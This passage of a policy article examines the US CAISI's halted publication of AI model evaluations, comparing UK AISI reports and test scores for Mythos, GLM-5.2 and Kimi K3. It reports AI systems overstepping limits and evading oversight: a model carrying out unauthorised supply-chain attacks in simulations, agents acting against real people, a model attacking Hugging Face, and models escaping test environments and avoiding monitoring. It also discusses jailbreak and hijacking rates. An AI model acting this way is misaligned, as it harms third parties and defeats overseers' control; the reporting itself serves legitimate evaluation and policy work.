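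Remler also makes a national-security argument for publishing. He wants the government to restrict some Chinese models, and thinks a ban without public evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. Restrictions based on published tests would be easier to defend in court and harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. Officials who share his aims should want CAISI to publish more reports on Chinese models, and to publish them sooner.

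Another benefit is a check on companies' claims. When Britain set up its institute, most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders, including governments, could not verify the results, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper also argued that only governments can run some national-security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The need for such knowledge is a good reason for some secrecy, but it also means that a company's own report cannot fully replace a government's.

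Publication might also protect findings from political pressure, because an official would find it harder to soften a test result once it was public. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, does not discuss the halt in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but it warns that David Sacks and others close to Trump could intervene if they thought officials were holding up new models. Some AI developers had made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

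This protection is limited if officials can choose what to publish. According to NIST, Lutnick used the September 2025 release on DeepSeek to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI published no report on an American model in the eighteen months before the directive. Selective publication can mislead people too. A rule set in advance for which results are published, and when, would protect better against pressure than a general preference for openness. The Brennan Center wants Congress to go further and consider an independent testing authority.

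### Do scores need the same protection as flaws?

The case for secrecy is weakest for overall capability scores. In CAISI's July tables, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. These scores rank the models but don't show how to carry out an attack. Attackers can already roughly rank models that are on sale by trying them or reading the developers' advertising.

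Before a model is released, publishing a high score might reveal the company's plans to competitors or show a foreign intelligence service that the model is worth stealing. This reason for secrecy mostly disappears at launch, when the company usually announces how good the model is anyway.

Test questions and classified thresholds deserve much more protection, but scores can be published without revealing them, as CAISI already does with PortBench. Testing itself may be a more serious source of leaks. According to NIST, CAISI ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so its questions passed through computers it did not control. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists guarantees against logging as one way to protect tests from the companies whose models the institute examines. Banning reports would not prevent questions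 from leaking during testing.

The case for secrecy is strong for software flaws, but only until they are fixed. The tester can tell the maker, wait for a fix and then publish, and the order's new clearinghouse is meant to coordinate this. CAISI can also measure a model's hacking skill without exposing new flaws. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and gives the model the existing patch for each one.

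Weaknesses in safeguards are the hardest to judge, partly because hijacking and jailbreaking have different victims. Hijacking harms the agent's owner, who can switch models or restrict what the agent may do after learning of the weakness. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, so publishing a weakness helps the attacker choose a model, while the eventual victim can do little with the information. The case for publishing hijacking rates is stronger than the case for publishing jailbreaking rates.

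The security risk also depends on how much detail a report gives. The British institute's 2024 paper reported that people could break some models' safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and that more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. It did not name the models in that passage or print the prompts. CAISI's July report does name the models, but describes its attacks only as the best of a set that was already public. Its biology test doesn't check accuracy, so the report leaves out the result that would be most useful to a would-be poisoner.

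The timing of publication should depend partly on whether anyone can fix the weakness. A company can repair a closed model on its own servers, so a delay gives it time to act. If officials kept a weakness in an open-weight model secret for years, the downloaded copies would be no safer, and more people would download the model in the meantime.

### How much of the DeepSeek reports would have been secret?

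On these arguments, the national-security case for keeping the results secret is very weak. CAISI tested open-weight models that anyone, including the Chinese government, could already examine, and no American company had given it those models in confidence.

| Published finding | What secrecy might protect | Who would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro's eight-month lag | Almost nothing | Officials tracking Chinese progress |
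| Cost of completing tasks | Nothing | Buyers |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | Nothing | Users, and an administration that had asked for these results |
| Hacking scores | A little, because they show how far a free model could help an attacker | People defending networks |
| Hijacking rates | A little, because they identify easy targets | Companies building agents |
| Jailbreak rates | Somewhat more, because they identify a willing accomplice | Companies deciding whether to host the model |

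The V4 Pro report, the last before the directive, has nothing in the table's bottom two rows. According to NIST, its hacking score came from challenges on a university's cybersecurity platform, which weakens a possible objection to that score.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the September 2025 report. Remler wrote in Just Security that one of the DeepSeek models never refused CAISI's requests for help with hacking or fraud, such as taking over webcams or running romance scams. A fraudster might find that useful, but could also discover it in a few minutes by asking the model. NIST's announcement gave success rates without the wording of the attacks.

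Others have published comparable warnings. Remler cites CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. He also cites Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that the model distorted facts about the Baltic states. Estonia borders Russia, and its intelligence service evidently saw no harm in criticising a Chinese model publicly.

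CAISI's reports could help DeepSeek fix its models. That would benefit American companies already using the models, though a government hoping to discourage their use might not welcome it.

### What did Britain publish about Mythos?

UK AISI is the best comparison because it tested the same American models and kept publishing. It published its evaluation of Mythos within a week of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, when the public could not use the model.

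According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It finished the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

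The institute also made clear that nobody was defending the simulated networks and that Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results showed that Mythos could attack a small, poorly defended network after getting inside, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The institute advised organisations to install updates promptly, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs.

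This information was useful to people who had not been invited to the Treasury's meeting with the heads of large banks, and it was more measured than much of the talk about Mythos. The software developer Willison (2026) saw the evaluation as independent support for Anthropic's claims. He also relayed Drew Breunig's observation that Mythos kept doing better as the testers spent more on running it. Breunig concluded that defenders would have to outspend attackers to find flaws. Attackers could draw the same lesson, but they did not have access to Mythos.

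A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it finished the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. Mythos was still not on general release, so Anthropic had presumably given the institute access again despite the publication of the first report. Publication also did not deter Microsoft, which announced a partnership with the institute on 5 May, a few weeks after the first Mythos results.

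This offers limited reassurance, because the first report largely confirmed what Anthropic had said about its own product. Harsher findings would be a better test of whether companies tolerate publication. The AI Security Institute's index of its posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists one from 28 September on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks target the software or suppliers that others depend on. It is too early to know whether the institute will lose any access because of findings like this.

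The institute has also published work on more dangerous subjects. In February it introduced an automated technique for producing "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and publishing its own failures makes its reports on other organisations' failures more believable.

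Britain's approach shows that a government can protect sensitive information and still report a model's scores. The institute's 2024 rule was to release selected results and restrict anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security, and it withheld its biology findings on Claude that year. Staff get access to sensitive material only if they need it, and they use code names for companies and tests. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency, public understanding and trust as reasons for publishing a broader report on AI progress.

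### What would silence from CAISI protect?

Keeping results secret would protect few facts about the general hacking ability of American models. UK AISI published results on Mythos and GPT-5.5 in the spring, and the developers publish a good deal themselves. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos named some of the products in which the model had found flaws. Developers also issue system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. Transformer reports that the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

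These disclosures don't replace CAISI's. A developer decides what goes into its system card and has a commercial interest in how the model looks, so it may play down a weakness or play up a frightening ability. UK AISI is independent of the companies, but it is strange for American lawmakers to depend on a foreign government for public tests of American products. CAISI may also know things the British do not, through its work with the NSA and other agencies. It could protect that knowledge by leaving it out of public reports, without keeping all its results secret.

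The comparison is different for Chinese models. According to Remler, UK AISI published no separate assessment of one until its joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3 in July 2026. Z.ai released no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. Until that summer, CAISI was therefore the main government source of public tests on Chinese models. A halt that included them would have deprived the public of the most information where there was the least reason for secrecy.

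The gap has since narrowed. In July UK AISI also published a comparison that put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind leading closed models in hacking. After that, CAISI could hardly have kept secret roughly how far behind these models were by withholding its own estimate.

Keeping results secret can also protect officials from contradiction. A public CAISI report on Fable 5 might have supported or undermined the Commerce Department's action against it. There is no evidence that anyone stopped the reports for this reason, and the directive came before that action. But officials would have an interest in keeping the results secret whether or not secrecy made anyone safer.

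### Could CAISI publish some results and hold back others?

CAISI's DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 reports already combine public scores with private test questions, much as UK AISI does. This protects the tests from developers and gives readers most of what they need, but outsiders have to trust CAISI to write fair questions and mark them properly.

A trusted group outside CAISI could check the questions without publishing them. NIST has announced a programme to give researchers a "sequestered testbed environment", kept apart from the people whose systems it tests. A similar arrangement could let academics examine how CAISI scores a model while the questions stayed hidden.

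Delaying publication makes sense for newly discovered flaws and unreleased models. CAISI could give its findings to the company, wait until the company fixes the flaw or launches the model, and then publish. The old institute did roughly this with o1. But a delay needs an end date. Without one, results can sit unpublished for months, as those on DeepSeek-R1 did, and a report is of limited use once the developer has replaced the model. There is rarely a reason to delay results on open-weight models.

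Redacted summaries would work better for the new classified system than for CAISI's ordinary work. Each year the government could tell Congress and the public how many models it had tested, how many had passed the threshold and what kinds of danger it had found, without naming unreleased products or revealing the tests. This would meet some of Hickok's objections. But the summaries would be a poor substitute for CAISI's full reports, because officials could select the flattering parts and readers would have no scores to check them against.

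Under any of these arrangements, someone has to decide what is too dangerous to release. The NSA is well placed to spot a detail that would help a foreign hacker, but an intelligence agency will tend to see the risks of disclosure more readily than the benefits. CAISI could make the first decision and give security agencies a short period to object to particular passages, with written reasons. The agencies could still remove a working jailbreak or an unpatched flaw, but they would have to explain why it was dangerous to publish information such as the price of running DeepSeek.

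## How did AI companies and Congress respond?

OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI a week before the June directive became public and again five weeks afterwards, but the second time it did not mention the halt. In Congress, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish, and Representative Ro Khanna asked why it had stopped. The CAISI bill that a House committee approved in June would allow, but not require, the centre to publish its evaluations.

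### What did OpenAI ask for?

OpenAI released its plan for CAISI, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The plan was not a reaction to the directive, which the Wall Street Journal reported a week later. OpenAI praised the order as a step forward but wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to oversee the most advanced models, while the White House had put the NSA in charge of judging the risks, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out.

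The company wanted Congress to start by making CAISI permanent and funding it properly. CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official, and the centre would be able to hire quickly at competitive pay. Security agencies would lend it staff and data, and it would have access to classified computers. This would address the best argument for giving the work to the intelligence agencies, that CAISI's experts might not see classified information.

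Once CAISI could handle the work, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. The law would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the company could release the model without penalty.

Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would have to disclose the evaluation's findings and explain how it had responded. An instruction like the June directive would therefore have mattered less, because the developer would still have had to disclose the findings even if CAISI couldn't publish them. But the paper doesn't specify whether the developer would have to release CAISI's full report or could summarise it, and a summary might leave out the embarrassing parts.

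### Why would a company want the government to test its models?

OpenAI said its reason was that the government has resources no company can copy, such as classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. It also argued that no single company should decide how fast AI develops.

OpenAI had commercial reasons too. It wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks, so that it would face one set of rules instead of separate ones in California, New York and Illinois. Lawmakers would probably accept that more easily if a credible federal tester took over. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, which would favour companies that CAISI already tested. Testing by an agency that cannot block a release also gives a company something like an endorsement at fairly low risk.

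Some of these benefits depend on publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American-led international forum to provide impartial analysis of what AI models can do. Foreign governments and customers have little reason to trust an American test if they cannot see the results. A company also has reasons to prefer that results stay unpublished, since a bad result could hurt a launch. OpenAI's plan would have let the developer announce bad results itself.

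Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test their models, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). Anthropic had already made a testing agreement. These agreements show that the companies accepted CAISI as a tester, but they aren't evidence of what the companies thought about publication. A company might well prefer to receive the findings without its customers seeing them.

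### What did OpenAI say after the directive?

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, returned to the subject on 15 July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI in the process. He did not mention the halt, and he described CAISI as "strengthened under President Trump" about five weeks after the Journal reported that Trump's officials had stopped CAISI from publishing evaluations.

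Lehane's July request was also a little vaguer than OpenAI's in June. In June, OpenAI wanted CAISI to be the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. In July, Lehane asked Congress to "carefully consider" how CAISI should work with the rest of the government and what role it should have in testing. He wanted companies to publish their own risk assessments and the results, so he did not oppose publication in general.

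OpenAI had good reason to be tactful, because it was discussing the new testing framework with the administration and had just agreed to limit its next models to partners that officials had vetted. Lehane criticized the process gently. He found it understandable that the government was testing models before finishing the framework, but he warned that an "undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent system. There is no evidence that OpenAI considered a public protest and decided against it. It may have cared more about getting predictable tests than about who published the results.

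### Senator Budd's letter

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He first argued that leading AI companies regularly work with outside groups that test their models, and that open findings help later researchers. He regarded CAISI as central to the government's support for this work and as a tester that the companies trusted.

His second argument was about China. CAISI had publicly compared Chinese and American models and shown businesses that DeepSeek's models had serious security weaknesses. According to the letter from Senator Budd's office, this helped American researchers and companies avoid unsafe Chinese products.

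The argument about China is stronger than the one about research, because businesses had few other public tests of Chinese models to consult. The research argument applies better to CAISI's papers on testing methods than to its scores for particular models, and the directive is not known to have covered those papers.

Budd avoided attacking the new testing system. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that the government needed to protect critical infrastructure. He also listed dangers that call for security specialists, such as foreign theft of American technology and "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together to give private companies better help. The two had already worked together on OpenAI's o1 and still published the results.

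In his letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible", to allow publication. An official could have accepted that wording and still published nothing, on the grounds that publication was not possible. Budd set no deadline and did not ask who had ordered the halt or why. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was blunter than the letter.

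Several senators made a similar appeal to competition in a letter about restrictions on AI models on 4 August. They warned that American companies could not thrive under "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese models seemed cheaper and more predictable, and they wanted a clear public framework (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The day before, a White House official had announced that the administration's framework was finished and would stay private.

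### Representative Khanna's letter

Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August as the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He was more confrontational than Budd, and he wanted answers by 1 September. Khanna (2026) asked four questions:

1. Why had the White House removed Collin Burns and Chris Fall from CAISI's leadership, why had CAISI taken down its page on the company agreements, and why had officials blocked its model assessments?
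2. How was the department responding to the security problems of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model from Moonshot AI, and how would it prevent similar incidents with later models?
3. How would the department measure and reduce the dangers of advanced Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director?
4. Would CAISI test future Chinese models for disinformation, propaganda and Communist Party talking points?

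The first question is the most direct request any member of Congress is known to have made for an explanation of the June directive. It also includes a mistaken, or at least disputed, claim that the White House had "ousted" Fall. Earlier in the letter, Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned.

In his second question, Khanna quoted an assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI had published in July, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI was therefore still publishing something about Chinese models despite the reported ban.

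The fourth question was about tests for Chinese censorship and propaganda, which were missing from CAISI's latest reports. Khanna accused CAISI of refusing to publish such findings, but it may not have run the tests. The directive also doesn't fully explain the omission, because the V4 Pro report had already left the subject out a month earlier. Khanna correctly pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had asked for this work.

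Khanna's letter cited estimates that Chinese models were only three to six months behind American ones, a smaller gap than the eight months CAISI had found for V4 Pro in May. Regular public reports from CAISI could have shown whether the gap was really closing or people were measuring it differently.

Khanna was in the House minority, so he could not force Lutnick to answer. If he or Budd received any reply, it did not lead to a public explanation of the directive.

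### How much money would CAISI need?

The administration was more open about CAISI's budget. At a House Science Committee hearing in July, Kratsios told Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said AI experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted talented people to join the government for a few years to test models, which OpenAI also proposed.

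Obernolte thought CAISI's work would actually cost closer to $100 million a year, or ten times what it received in 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. To show why the work was urgent, he cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had got out of control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools.

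Obernolte had already sought the larger sum in June, when the committee considered his bill on CAISI. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. He proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the amount to endanger the bill, Roll Call reported. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment. The amendment would only have raised the funding limit, because Congress provides the money in separate spending bills.

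FedScoop's account of the hearing includes no question about the halt, although Kratsios would have been a good person to ask because Budd had written to him about it less than a month before. A larger budget would pay for more tests but would not by itself let anyone outside the government see the results.

### Would the bills require CAISI to publish?

Obernolte was already planning to write CAISI into law before the directive. MeriTalk reported that he announced the plan at a House hearing in January and that it built on the recommendations of a bipartisan AI task force he had helped lead in the previous Congress. He and four colleagues introduced the bill on 18 June as H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would rename the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

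The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which Obernolte offered to the committee, has a paragraph headed "Optional publication". Under it, the director "may" publish evaluations of American or foreign models "as the Director determines appropriate". Like the words "as appropriate" in the AI Action Plan, this does not require the director to publish.

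The paragraph might still give CAISI some protection, because it lets the centre's director decide whether to publish. A director who wanted to publish could tell the White House that Congress had given the decision to CAISI. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill includes no fixed term or protection from dismissal. After a call like the one CAISI apparently got in June, a director could also decide that publishing was not appropriate, without anyone breaking the law.

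Another part of the bill could make reports on American models harder to publish. CAISI would need a company's consent to publish any information the company had shared with it under the bill. It is unclear from the text whether this includes what CAISI learns by testing a model that the company has handed over. If it does, the company could block publication of the results. If the rule covers only the company's own documents, CAISI could still publish its test scores. The rule would not restrict reports on Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI can download without asking. The bill might therefore preserve CAISI's recent practice of reporting publicly on Chinese models but not on American ones.

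Some other provisions would make the system more open. CAISI would have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, including the capabilities that make them important for national security, whereas Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified threshold. CAISI's director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The Commerce Department would give two congressional committees a yearly comparison of American AI and that of foreign adversaries, though the bill does not require it to publish the comparison.

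The House Science Committee's record of the June meeting lists seven amendments to Obernolte's text. Members added work on standards for AI agents, explaining how models reach their answers, and AI that does AI research. They withdrew proposals on child safety, funding and hiring. None of the seven concerned publishing evaluations, although the committee met about two weeks after the Journal's story. The committee then approved the bill 29 to 0.

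### What about the other bills?

A Senate bill from February, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), would also establish the centre by law. Its sponsors were the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. The bill gives the centre a gentler mission than H.R. 9363 does, focused on voluntary best practices for assessing AI. The centre would have to publish security tools and guidelines, but the bill's list of functions does not require it to publish results for particular models.

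The Senate bill would let the director release information that is "aggregated" and "deidentified". A report that names Claude or GPT is neither, so this permission would not cover the reports CAISI had been publishing, though the same passage does not forbid reports based on public information. The bill would also let only the company and CAISI see the company's confidential material. Read strictly, that could stop CAISI from sharing the material with the NSA, which would make the cooperation Budd wanted harder.

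Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were also working on a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. Their draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft took its text on CAISI from the Future of AI Innovation Act.

Under the draft, the public would get information mainly from the companies. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish reports on the risks of their models. CAISI would certify outside auditors to check whether the companies complied, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This system could continue even if CAISI were ordered to stop publishing, but auditing a company's compliance is different from testing several companies' models in the same way and comparing the scores. Obernolte and Trahan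 later introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### Could CAISI's supporters use the defence bill?

H.R. 9363 is not known to have reached a full House vote since the committee approved it in June. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

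The annual defence bill would be an obvious way for Congress to act sooner, because lawmakers often add other measures to it. The AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend was part of the defence act for fiscal 2021. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Washington Sun reported in December that lawmakers were still considering adding stricter controls on AI chip exports, so the bill's contents were not yet final.

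The defence bill could affect the testing system that the administration set up in June, whatever happens to CAISI. The House version would extend the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information until 2035, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The government's clearinghouse for software flaws depends on that law, which was otherwise due to expire in December.

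### What did Congress do in the autumn?

Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, sent the administration a broader letter on AI safety, which Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee released on 13 October. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped from closed test environments, avoided monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. They wanted a national response that included standards, testing and auditing.

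The senators wanted CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to have a sufficient budget and enough technical experts to keep up with frontier models. They also wanted it, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test advanced models independently for serious security risks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* says they also wanted qualified outside testers to supplement the government's work. Outside testing would reduce the damage if one agency stopped publishing, as long as the testers were free to release their findings.

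The senators addressed the letter to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who also chaired the White House task force on superintelligence. Like Budd in June, they evidently thought the people who could decide CAISI's future worked outside the Commerce Department.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their seven-month investigation included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They grouped their recommendations under five headings, from building an American alternative to sharing more information about threats. One heading, "Know What Is Running", covers the difficulty of tracing a model after someone has downloaded, adapted and renamed it.

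The committees relied partly on the kind of finding that the June directive was supposed to stop. To show that Chinese models were becoming dangerous, they cited NIST's conclusion that a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model released so far. They also warned that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how Chinese models behave, which is a reason for more specialised testing. They put the secret material in a classified annex and published the rest.

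## What has CAISI published since the directive?

CAISI published its first assessment since the June directive on 17 July 2026. It covered Zhipu's model, and the House committees took their finding about that model from it. Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, and NIST has since listed an item on a third. CAISI has not published an assessment of an American model since the directive.

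### How did CAISI test GLM-5.2?

In late June, the newest CAISI evaluation on NIST's list of AI news was still the 1 May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model came out, and published it nine days later.

CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on rented servers, as it had done with V4 Pro. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

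The American comparison models were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To measure the most these models could do, CAISI ran the capability tests on versions without outer safeguards, such as filters that catch dangerous requests. These versions kept their trained tendency to refuse. In the separate tests of security and safeguards, CAISI left the filters on, as they would be for an ordinary customer.

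These are the percentages that NIST reported:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | no result | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
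| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 95.0 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. On the centre's capability scale, it was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. In hacking, it was about level with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 roughly six months behind the American frontier overall and four months behind in hacking. In May, CAISI had estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind.

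The gap may have closed less than those figures indicate. The July analysis left out the ARC-AGI-2 abstract puzzles, which V4 Pro had done badly on in May. GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro on six of the eight tests that both models took, but its lead was clearly larger than the margin of error only on the hacking challenges. It scored slightly lower than V4 Pro on PortBench, the only capability test in the table whose tasks are secret.

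CAISI's estimate for hacking has some independent support. In its own tests, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and like the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. UK AISI used those results to estimate a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it well behind even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

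### How secure was GLM-5.2?

GLM-5.2 did surprisingly well against hijacking. None of the attacks that CAISI chose from a public set of 31 worked on it. It also resisted CAISI's automated attack system for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

The automated test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so CAISI called the model "potentially more robust" than other Chinese models. But the result was much better than DeepSeek's in September 2025.

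The results on safeguards were mixed. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, including some about sabotage and evading security software. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the attack-building tasks, which stated no malicious purpose, so a criminal could get help by leaving out the motive.

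GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its tendency to refuse, so tests that rely on prompts alone understate how easy the model is to misuse.

The security and safeguards tests included DeepSeek V4 as a comparison model, which partly made up for the lack of such tests in the May report on V4 Pro.

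### What did the joint assessment of Kimi K3 find?

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make its weights available by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so companies could read it before the weights were due. The assessment came out a week after the model, whereas the GLM-5.2 assessment had taken a month. Remler, the former State Department official, wrote in Just Security that it showed how quickly the government could work "with clear direction".

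The assessment covered only hacking. The first test was ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2. Models earn credit for each stage they reach, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which reproduces the figures from NIST's chart. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

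GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in the assessment published six days earlier. Neither document explains the difference, which is larger than the margin of error in the earlier assessment. The two groups may have run the test differently, so Kimi K3's 32% may not be directly comparable with scores in the GLM-5.2 table.

The second test was the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI had used on Mythos in April. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Opus 4.6, a leading American model from February, had averaged 16 steps in April, so Kimi K3 was probably about as good at this task, if the test conditions were the same.

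Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. That is a serious ability for a model that anyone would soon be able to download, even though it trailed the American models by a wide margin.

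Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. This finding is narrower than the one on GLM-5.2 because the two institutes did not test whether Kimi K3 would refuse someone who announced a criminal purpose, and they reported no separate results for jailbreaks or biology.

### How much do the Kimi K3 scores prove?

UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and warned that they came from a small set of tests. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They also placed Kimi K3 on the chart of hacking ability using ExploitBench alone, so its position is less certain than the other models'. A model that is weak at attacking a browser may be better at other kinds of hacking.

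The simulated network was as undefended as it had been when Mythos was tested, and its designers had built in a route to the goal. Those limits apply to the American scores too, so they don't affect the comparison much.

The closed American models again ran without their outer safeguards, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but criminals normally get the public version with the filters on. For them, the practical advantage of an American model over Kimi K3 is probably smaller than the scores suggest, and Kimi K3 may sometimes be more useful.

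The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other things because of how it may have been trained. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have included few good examples of hacking. The theory fits the scores, but the assessment did not test it.

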